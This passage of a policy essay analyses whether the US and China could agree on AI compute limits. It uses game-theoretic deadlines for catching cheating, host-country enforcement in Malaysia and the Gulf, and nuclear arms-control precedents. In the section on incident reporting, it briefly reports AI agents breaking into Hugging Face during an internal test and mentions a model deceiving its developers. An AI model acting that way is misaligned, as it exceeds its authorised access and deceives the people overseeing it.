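Two rivals must catch cheating within 7 quarters, while states that ignore relative gains have 22. The rivals' deadline is sensitive to r, falling from 13 quarters at r = 0.25 to 3 at r = 0.75. At r = 1 no deal can hold, however quickly cheating is detected, because each rival values both mutual compliance and mutual cheating at zero.

This condition leaves out another advantage of having fewer parties, which is that full compliance is more likely. Suppose each party has a 95 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, perhaps because a faction or agency at home sometimes defies the government. The chance that everyone complies is about 90 per cent with two parties, 77 per cent with five and 36 per cent with twenty. Each of the five would have to be about 98 per cent reliable to match the two-party figure.

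A two-party deal is less likely to fail by accident, but it needs faster detection to discourage deliberate cheating. If the parties can detect violations within a year, that is fast enough at r = 0.5, and having two parties is better. If detection takes three years, a deal between two rivals fails even if both governments control their officials perfectly. The optimistic view of separate blocs therefore depends on how each side would check the other when neither supplies the other's chips.

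Inviting more countries to sign would not extend the shorter deadline. In the example, n is the number of rivals that fear one another equally. Adding Britain or Singapore to a treaty would leave Washington as worried about Beijing as before, and would add signatories who might break it.

A stag hunt gives the parties much more time to detect cheating. If mutual compliance is worth 4 and cheating alone is worth 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, two rivals with r = 0.5 are still somewhat tempted to cheat, because the cheated partner does so badly. But the threshold falls from 0.80 to one third, and they have 36 quarters (nine years) to detect cheating. Persuading both governments that a dangerous system would harm its builder could therefore help as much as better monitoring.

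The example also assumes that the game continues. Oye warns that a state considering a surprise attack is close to playing only once, since the attack changes what everyone can do afterwards. Breakout in AI might be similar if secretly training one system gave a state a decisive advantage. Its rival could not punish it later, so the last column of the table would not apply. For such games, Oye proposes dividing a deal into small steps, so that cheating at any one step gains little. For compute, that could mean lowering a cap in stages and checking compliance before each reduction.

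### Agreeing on terms before enforcing them

The example begins after the two sides have signed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that scholars of cooperation often skipped the bargaining that comes first. Governments can write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, and they must choose one before they can enforce it. Each may prefer several versions to no treaty and still disagree about which is best. When each is unsure of the least the other would accept, both have a reason to bluff and hold out.

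Concern for relative gains narrows the range of possible agreements. In the illustration, the two states get 6 units in total if both comply and 2 each if both cheat. If they ignored relative gains, each would accept any share above 2, so any division between 2–4 and 4–2 would be possible. With r = 0.5, each insists on at least 2.67, which shrinks the range to a third of its size. A 2.4–3.6 split would leave both better off in absolute terms, but the state getting 2.4 would refuse it.

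Fearon's second argument counts against the optimistic view. Political scientists usually want a long "shadow of the future", in which states expect to keep dealing with each other and care about what happens later. Fearon agrees that this makes a treaty easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes the terms matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. At d = 0.97, a state that delays a deal for a year loses about 11 per cent of the deal's value, and makes up the loss if holding out wins terms about 13 per cent better. At d = 0.80, it loses 59 per cent, so both sides have a reason to settle quickly. But at that value, two rivals with r = 0.5 must catch cheating within a single quarter for the treaty to be enforceable.

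If two compute blocs lasted, each government would expect to face the same rival for decades, which would probably make cheating on an agreement less attractive and stalling in negotiations more attractive. That balance could change if either government expected dangerous systems within two or three years, because it would have more to lose from delay than a government that regards AI as an ordinary industry.

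### Parity or a clear lead

The size of the gap between the two sides affects which terms each can accept. The five largest American owners hold about seven times as much compute as China, so a common ceiling at China's level would require them to shut down about six-sevenths of their chips. A freeze at existing levels would prevent China from catching up. If the two sides had equal compute, a common ceiling at their current level would also be a freeze, so they would have one less issue to negotiate.

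A limit on individual training runs, such as Scher and colleagues' cap, avoids comparing stocks, but it still restricts more heavily the side that could otherwise train larger models. A clear leader may not want a cap at all. Oye calls it "deadlock" when at least one side prefers an unrestricted race to mutual restraint. Monitoring doesn't help in a deadlock, because neither trust nor detection is the obstacle. He advises analysts who see conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why states missed a chance to cooperate. If Washington expects to win the race and thinks winning is worth the risk, its refusal to sign would be deadlock.

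The weaker side has its own reasons to refuse. It may distrust a stronger counterpart, as Tong Zhao described, and it may also expect to do better later, as the scholar who called the American curbs a "window period" does. A government that expects to catch up will prefer to negotiate after it has caught up.

Expectations about the trend may therefore matter more than the size of the gap. If both sides think the gap is closing, the leader has a reason to sign while its lead still gets it good terms, and the weaker side has a reason to wait. If both think it is widening, the weaker side should hurry and the leader should wait. Neither side has a reason to stall if they are roughly equal or both expect the gap to last. Brundage and Werner argue that Washington cannot hold China back indefinitely. By this reasoning, that is a reason for Americans to bargain now, but it may persuade Beijing to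 wait.

Parity has a drawback once a treaty is in force. When two sides are nearly equal, a small secret programme could put one of them ahead, so each will want quick and thorough checks. A state with a wide lead can wait for ambiguous evidence to become clear, since a modest violation won't overturn its advantage. But a wide lead also makes terms harder to agree, and the leader's greater tolerance for violations helps only if it signs. Parity therefore looks more promising overall, provided that detection is fast.

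It is also unclear whether the two governments are thinking of the gap in AI models or the gap in compute. Zhang reports that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AMD told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the American lead in AI had narrowed to a few months. China was then much closer to the US in models than in compute. The testimony is now a year and a half old, and the witnesses' companies stood to benefit if Congress took the Chinese challenge seriously, since faster approval for data centres was among the issues. Beijing could still cite its models to argue for equal terms, and Washington could cite its lead in chips to argue against them.

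### What separation does to each side's estimate of the gap

These calculations all require each government to know roughly where the other stands. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, used a game-theoretic model to study cases where they do not. A state's outside option is what it can fall back on without the agreement. Governments may fear that the policy changes a treaty requires will weaken that fallback and so reduce their bargaining power later. Urpelainen found that uncertainty about this effect is an obstacle to deep cooperation, which requires costly changes.

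For example, if Beijing accepted a deal under which it resumed buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers and Chinese factories expanded more slowly, it would be in a weaker position if the deal collapsed, and it could not know in advance how much weaker. Its reluctance to let H200s into the mainland is consistent with that concern, though protecting Chinese chipmakers could also be the reason. A complete domestic supply chain would reduce this problem, because Washington would have no supply to withhold if Beijing signed a limit and the two later fell out.

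Full separation could make Washington's estimate of China's compute less accurate. American officials can now track part of that compute through export licences, Nvidia's sales and the foreign machines that Chinese factories buy, and separation would remove those records. But it would also remove two of the worst unknowns in the present figures, the number of chips smuggled in and the amount of capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. China's stock would then depend mostly on how many chips its own factories could make, so the main unknown would be output from SMIC and any new Chinese factories.

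Separate blocs could give Washington a better or a worse estimate of China's compute, depending on how visible Chinese production proves to be. That compute may be harder to count under the half-separated system of 2026 than under a shared or fully divided one, because it comes from a mix of domestic output, foreign purchases, smuggling and renting. American compute is probably easier for China to estimate, because much of it belongs to companies that report their spending to shareholders, and independent researchers publish estimates of what those companies own.

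The kind of secrecy Paul Triolo fears would leave each side knowing less about the other's chips, models and algorithms. A government that cannot tell how advanced its rival is may assume the worst and race, or it may think it is ahead and see no need for a deal. The rival also has an incentive to mislead, either by hiding its strength to avoid alarm or by exaggerating it to win better terms.

Uncertainty about the compute gap matters more for some agreements than for others. A hotline works whether one side has a seventh of the other's compute or the same amount, so this uncertainty is no reason to refuse one. Under a training cap, each government gives up something whose value depends on what the other could do without the cap. Urpelainen's result suggests that uncertain governments will avoid or weaken this kind of commitment.

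## Whether each government can bind its own bloc

A two-party limit on AI training works only if Washington and Beijing can each enforce it on their own developers and on the foreign data centres that run on their bloc's chips.

### Developers at home

Export controls are the US government's most powerful legal tool over AI, and Congress designed them for sales abroad. An American company needs no export licence to install Nvidia chips in Texas, however large the model it trains on them.

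On 12 June 2026 the US government used export law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government can evidently cut off a finished model within hours. It is less clear that the same power could stop a training run, because a company could keep foreign nationals off the project and continue.

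Federal oversight of how companies develop models is mostly voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order President Trump signed in June lets officials examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Its signatories promise to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a testing method.

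Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed that day. A training cap would also have to cover the data centres of the other three, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

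Companies face more pressure than the accord's wording suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The paper also argues that one licensing bill now before Congress would in effect formalise how the administration already treats new models. Companies that need export licences have good reason to cooperate. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a limit enforced by informal pressure would outlast the president who applied it.

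A lasting limit would need a statute or a treaty. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone votes. Democrats won 56 seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so even if they all voted for a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans.

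The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. Since 2023 developers have had to file many public-facing generative AI services with the internet regulator. Officials also control which chips companies may use. They held up the H200s in Hong Kong, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing could probably impose a training cap faster than Washington could. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether it would want to, because officials give many such instructions privately.

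Even an incident hotline depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country.

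The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, though California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A bill in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a company to slow or shut down a system, and could fine it up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

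The bill might still not have covered the incident that prompted it. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. China's deadlines are stricter. Since November 2025, network operators there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That duty would cover a break-in, but not necessarily a model that deceived its developers without damaging a network.

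### Countries that host the chips

Malaysia is the clearest test of whether a host country will follow the power that supplies its chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day before the November rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements.

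Complying looks cheaper for Malaysia than losing American chips. CIMB, a bank, estimates that in the worst case the curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Washington can also blacklist companies in countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA (2026) reported, and has already blacklisted several in the region.

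Malaysia's government is more willing than able to act. Johari's ministry had no details of the data centres' Chinese customers, because operators had never had to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building and power, so they may not know who uses the chips. The government plans a disclosure law but does not expect to put its data-centre bill before parliament until 2027, and existing data centres must have their American licences by February.

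The planned law also covers only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so a Malaysian data centre could run Huawei chips without having to tell either Washington or Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia therefore belongs to the American bloc only to the extent that it buys American chips. This matters little while Huawei cannot fill its orders at home, but it would matter more if Huawei had chips to spare.

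Singapore is home to Megaspeed, the company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is under scrutiny in Kuala Lumpur. Neither host government can see the whole business from its own territory. The Gulf states are tied more closely to the United States because they accepted American standards in return for chips. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, also agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Gulf states still have the money and energy to switch suppliers if Chinese chips become good enough.

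Europe is an American ally that writes its own rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission. The law presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American company that sells such a model in Europe must therefore send the Commission reports that no general federal law requires it to send to the US government. Brazil is harder to place. It faces the same American licence requirement as Malaysia, but its government has close ties with both powers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can add other countries to the list.

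The lower the parties set the limit, the more of these countries could shelter forbidden work. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 750 H100s can reach in just over two weeks. With cooling, those chips draw only about a megawatt, so almost any country could house them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and far more power, so it is harder to hide and fewer countries could host it. A low cap gives more protection against dangerous models but requires the two powers to police many more places.

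Each host country whose compliance the deal depends on also reduces the advantage of having only two parties. In the earlier illustration, two governments that each had a 95 per cent chance of complying would both comply about 90 per cent of the time. If the deal also depended on the five countries under the new licence requirement, and each had the same chance of complying, all seven would comply about 70 per cent of the time. A lapse by Malaysia would do less damage than one by the United States, but the other side might not believe it was accidental.

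The US government's legal authority over these data centres is also unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS then backed a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If a court agreed, the government could still license chip sales, but it might lose control over what foreign owners do with the chips afterwards.

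### What crosses between the blocs

Chips and models also cross from one bloc to the other without either government's consent. Besides the smuggling described earlier, a compliance failure at TSMC let Huawei get millions of advanced chips, according to Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*. Chung also cites reports that iFlytek, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's chips, used intermediaries to rent restricted ones from Amazon's cloud service.

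Smuggling should decline if Chinese factories can make enough good chips. But a training cap would give people a new reason to use chips already smuggled in, because a developer planning a forbidden run would want hardware that isn't on any official list. Beijing would have to find those chips inside China, where their owners have spent years hiding them from American investigators.

Once a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are published, they cannot be recalled, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on whatever chips are available. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed that category. Each government could still forbid its own developers to publish models above some level of capability, but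 a single lapse on either side would make the model permanently available in every country.

### How two rivals policed nuclear technology

The United States and the Soviet Union once faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, which their allies and customers also wanted. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature the following year. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, these members gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

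*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the nonproliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers. Companies collude when they agree not to compete over something, such as price, because competition would leave them all worse off. Both superpowers lost influence when other states acquired the bomb, but either might lose an ally by pressing it too hard to go without one. If each could count on the other to restrain its allies, it could press its own with less risk.

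Several episodes fit this account. Washington dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which Moscow had opposed because it would have given West Germany a role. In 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. The Soviet Union made its East European allies return spent reactor fuel, which also contains plutonium. In 1977 Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, several governments pressured Pretoria, and the test did not take place.

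The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer model for chips. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common rules for nuclear sales in 1978. They wanted to stop a customer refused by one supplier from buying from another.

Washington can impose conditions on Malaysia today because Malaysia has no other source of advanced chips in quantity. Once Huawei can export freely, those conditions may send customers to China unless Beijing imposes the same ones. Separate blocs would therefore make an agreement between the two governments more necessary, but they would also make responsibilities clearer. When ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Washington regulates the chips and Beijing regulates the user. If each bloc used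 only its own chips, each government could take responsibility for its own hardware wherever it ran.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that governments may police their partners less strictly when rivalry intensifies. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite its work on a nuclear bomb, because Washington needed Pakistan's help in arming Afghan fighters against Soviet troops. An American president might similarly overlook a forbidden training run in the Gulf if objecting would drive an important customer to Huawei. Beijing would be just as tempted to overlook violations by its own customers.

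AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that many governments want large AI industries, whereas most NPT members never had a serious weapons programme to give up. But a cap on the largest training runs would spare most of a host country's data-centre income. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg that the country's data centres also provide cloud services, and that Western companies dominate the largest ones, mostly for their own use.

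### The objection from countries without a vote

India has never signed the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Brazil stayed out until 1998. In the early 1970s its ambassador in Washington, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, accused the great powers of using such treaties to freeze the distribution of world power.

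Middle powers could make the same complaint about a US–China limit on AI. Their people could be harmed by an accident at an American or Chinese laboratory, but the US and Chinese governments would decide how much risk was acceptable. Those governments might also write the rules to protect their own companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should work together on AI so they would not have to choose between the great powers and the largest technology companies.

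The NPT overcame much of this resistance, and about 190 states are now members. Many joined because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and the promise of civilian nuclear technology helped. A US–China agreement could offer chips to countries that accept inspections, a bargain the Gulf states have already struck in part with Washington. But the NPT also gives non-nuclear states a say in how it runs, through a joint review every five years and seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. If Washington and Beijing gave countries such as Malaysia and Brazil a similar say, they would lose some of the simplicity of a two-party deal.

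## How the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements without shared suppliers

While they were restraining other countries through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated limits on their own weapons. Each had its own designers, factories and test ranges, most of them secret, and neither depended on the other for any part of a missile, so Washington could not slow a Soviet missile programme by withholding components. The treaties they made from 1972 to 1991 suggest that an agreement on compute does not need a shared supply chain.

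### Counting from orbit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles, because each side expected the other to respond to defences by building more missiles to overwhelm them. The Interim Agreement froze long-range missile launchers for five years. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, lists 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States at the time and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction.

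Each government checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites could count silos, which are large and take months to dig, but they could not see how many missiles a factory had made or how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers but not warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to a single missile, and both countries did so on a large scale over the next decade.

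Washington had first proposed a freeze in January 1964, with on-site inspections. Moscow rejected the inspectors, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants either. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that SALT I succeeded where the freeze failed because satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors.

The formal talks took two and a half years and followed nearly six years of failed approaches. The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would talk, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later delayed the start by more than a year. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in land-based missiles, so a freeze that would have locked it into second place in 1964 no longer did so by 1972. The talks stalled over whether to limit missile defences alone, as Moscow wanted, until the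 two governments settled in May 1971 on a permanent treaty for defences and some limits on offensive missiles.

The parties could sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, describes how the ABM Treaty appealed both to people who wanted disarmament or a stable balance and to people who wanted an American advantage.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for tracking the intermediate-range missiles that worried Europe in the late 1970s, because these were on mobile launchers and could move at night. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and to support talks on limiting the Soviet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The talks began in October 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when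 the American missiles started to arrive, and the two sides did not agree to resume talks until January 1985, according to a summary by NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials thought the inspectors would look for weaknesses in their weapons. Once a deal seemed possible, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants, including stealth and radar technology. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

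The two sides solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could see. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were almost identical, but their second stages differed in size. American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gate. When a large enough container came out, they could use an X-ray scanner to measure the second stage without learning the other details of a permitted missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, on the same terms. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the American mission lasted 13 years.

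Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, six years after talks began. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within three years after it took effect, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, according to Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank.

Several things had to happen first. Sandia National Laboratories, which had begun work on gate monitoring in late 1983, built a full-scale test site. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. Moscow also dropped its demand that Washington first give up its planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. NATO's approval, the last major requirement, came in the summer of 1987, according to the State Department's *Milestones*.

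Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. From 2014, the State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught this missile, because another company built it.

### START I and its successors

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 limited each side's long-range arsenal to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. The governments exchanged lists of the number, location and capabilities of their weapons, and updated them every six months. Inspectors visited bases at short notice to check the lists. They didn't have to search the whole country, because a single missile in the wrong place could expose a false declaration.

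START I also covered telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Foreign listeners could use figures such as acceleration and fuel use to work out how much weight the missile could carry. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting some of these signals in the 1970s. START I banned encryption with few exceptions and required each side to hand over recordings of the telemetry from its test flights.

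The START I negotiations took nine years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing the treaty, which took effect only in December 1994, once Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all accepted its obligations.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main check | Length of talks | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
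| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Launchers and missile defences | Satellites | 2½ years | Better satellites; Soviet catch-up in missiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | None | About 3 years | American renunciation of its own programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles, 500–5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | 6 years | American missiles in Europe; Soviet acceptance of inspectors |
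| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Data exchanges, inspections, telemetry | 9 years | INF inspections; a promise to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar |

Later agreements could take less time to negotiate. Negotiators finished New START in 2010 after about a year, partly because they could adapt the procedures of START I. But Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026.

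A compute agreement would have no earlier inspection system to copy. If Washington and Beijing started negotiating a training cap in December 2026 and took as long as the INF negotiators did, they would sign it in early 2033. Even at the pace of SALT I, they would sign it in mid-2029, and the chips and models it covered would have changed several times by then.

### What made cheating costly

Neither superpower could cut off supplies to the other's missile factories, so each relied mainly on its ability to build more weapons itself. The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests were in danger. In 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would stop observing the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the Senate had never ratified but both sides had said they would respect.

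Because they had separate industries, the United States and the Soviet Union could each more credibly threaten to outbuild the other if an agreement collapsed, since neither needed the other's help to do it. China in 2026 could not credibly make that threat if a cap on AI training collapsed, because its chip factories still need foreign machines. A complete Chinese supply chain would make the threat credible and give Washington another reason to keep its side of the deal.

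Small violations also brought little advantage. Each side had thousands of warheads and could retaliate after a first strike, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war. This reasoning would not apply to AI if a single breakout could be decisive.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987, and in 1988 the Reagan administration said it could not conclude the START arms treaty until the violation was corrected. The Soviet foreign minister,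 Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

Later Soviet accounts suggest that officials chose the site because building there was cheaper than building two radars in the far north. The Soviet government also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

Satellites detected the violation in this case, and the prospect of another treaty gave Washington leverage that didn't depend on Soviet purchases. But the Soviet Union took six years after the discovery to admit the violation, and the leaders who admitted it wanted better relations for many other reasons. A Soviet government with no interest in START would have had less reason to concede.

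### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969, so the United States had little to give up and did not insist on inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

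The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Moscow had violated the treaty for most of two decades and faced almost no penalty.

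Satellites were little help because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. A training cap has a similar weakness, since the outside of a data centre does not show what it is computing. The discovery did not lead to better checks either. In the 1990s the US government opposed routine inspections under the convention, largely to protect its own biological defence programme.

### How inspection can reveal too much

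That American refusal fits Coe and Vaynman's main argument. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access may show an enemy where and how to attack. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without making the state too vulnerable, the states will not agree, even if both would rather have a limit than an arms race.

They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches for it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

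δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, which is also the largest possible reward for compliance. G is how much better off a cheater is if it gets the new weapon than if it is caught and the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. In each period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ discounts the future, as in the earlier illustration. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

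The faster cheating can succeed, the better the other side must be at catching it. For example, take the invented values S = 10, G = 30, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.97 per quarter. If cheating has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each quarter, the other side needs only a 5 per cent chance per quarter of catching it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the other side needs a 44 per cent chance. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked without inspectors partly because battleships took years to build, whereas a training run can take weeks or months.

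Inspections raise τ, but they can also change who would win a conflict. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. The US government took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, which the CIA was then trying to do.

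An AI agreement could run into the same problem. Inspectors in an American data centre might learn about unreleased models, customers or military work. Inspectors in a Chinese chip factory would learn which foreign machines it needs, and Washington could use that information to write better export controls. That risk would shrink if China had a complete supply chain, because the controls would have less to cut off. Separation could therefore make Beijing more willing to open its factories, but it would also remove the trade records that outsiders now use to learn about them.

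Coe and Vaynman see some ways to ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it is complying, though each side would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that its rival had not infiltrated them. Better satellites and sensors can reduce the need for inspections, but Vaynman warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that improved monitoring may also help states spy, which makes them more reluctant to permit it. Open societies are also easier to check without their cooperation, so China needs fewer inspections of the United States than the United States needs of China.

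The INF talks also show how hard it is to predict whether a trade-off will block a deal. In 1983, an analyst could reasonably have predicted that Moscow would never let American inspectors live beside a missile plant, but it later agreed to this. The Soviet leadership reversed its view of inspections in about two years, partly because it changed its mind about its own generals.

### Whether AI resembles missiles or satellites

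*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the same rivals could limit some technologies and not others. It compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Long-range missiles are easy to identify and have few uses, so they suit arms control. Nuclear plants are hard to classify, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about anything else. Almost no agreements have emerged on technologies that are both hard to classify and widely used, a category the paper calls the "dead zone".

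From 1978 the Carter administration sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian space systems. No ban followed, though the two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in the same period. The two countries had separate suppliers in all three cases, so that cannot explain why only the anti-satellite talks failed.

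Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike, and a state that lets outsiders examine its algorithms may expose secrets about many weapons and products at once. They think governments would do better to restrict what states do with AI than to limit who has it, for example by banning its use to attack nuclear command systems. The weakness of such a rule is that a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

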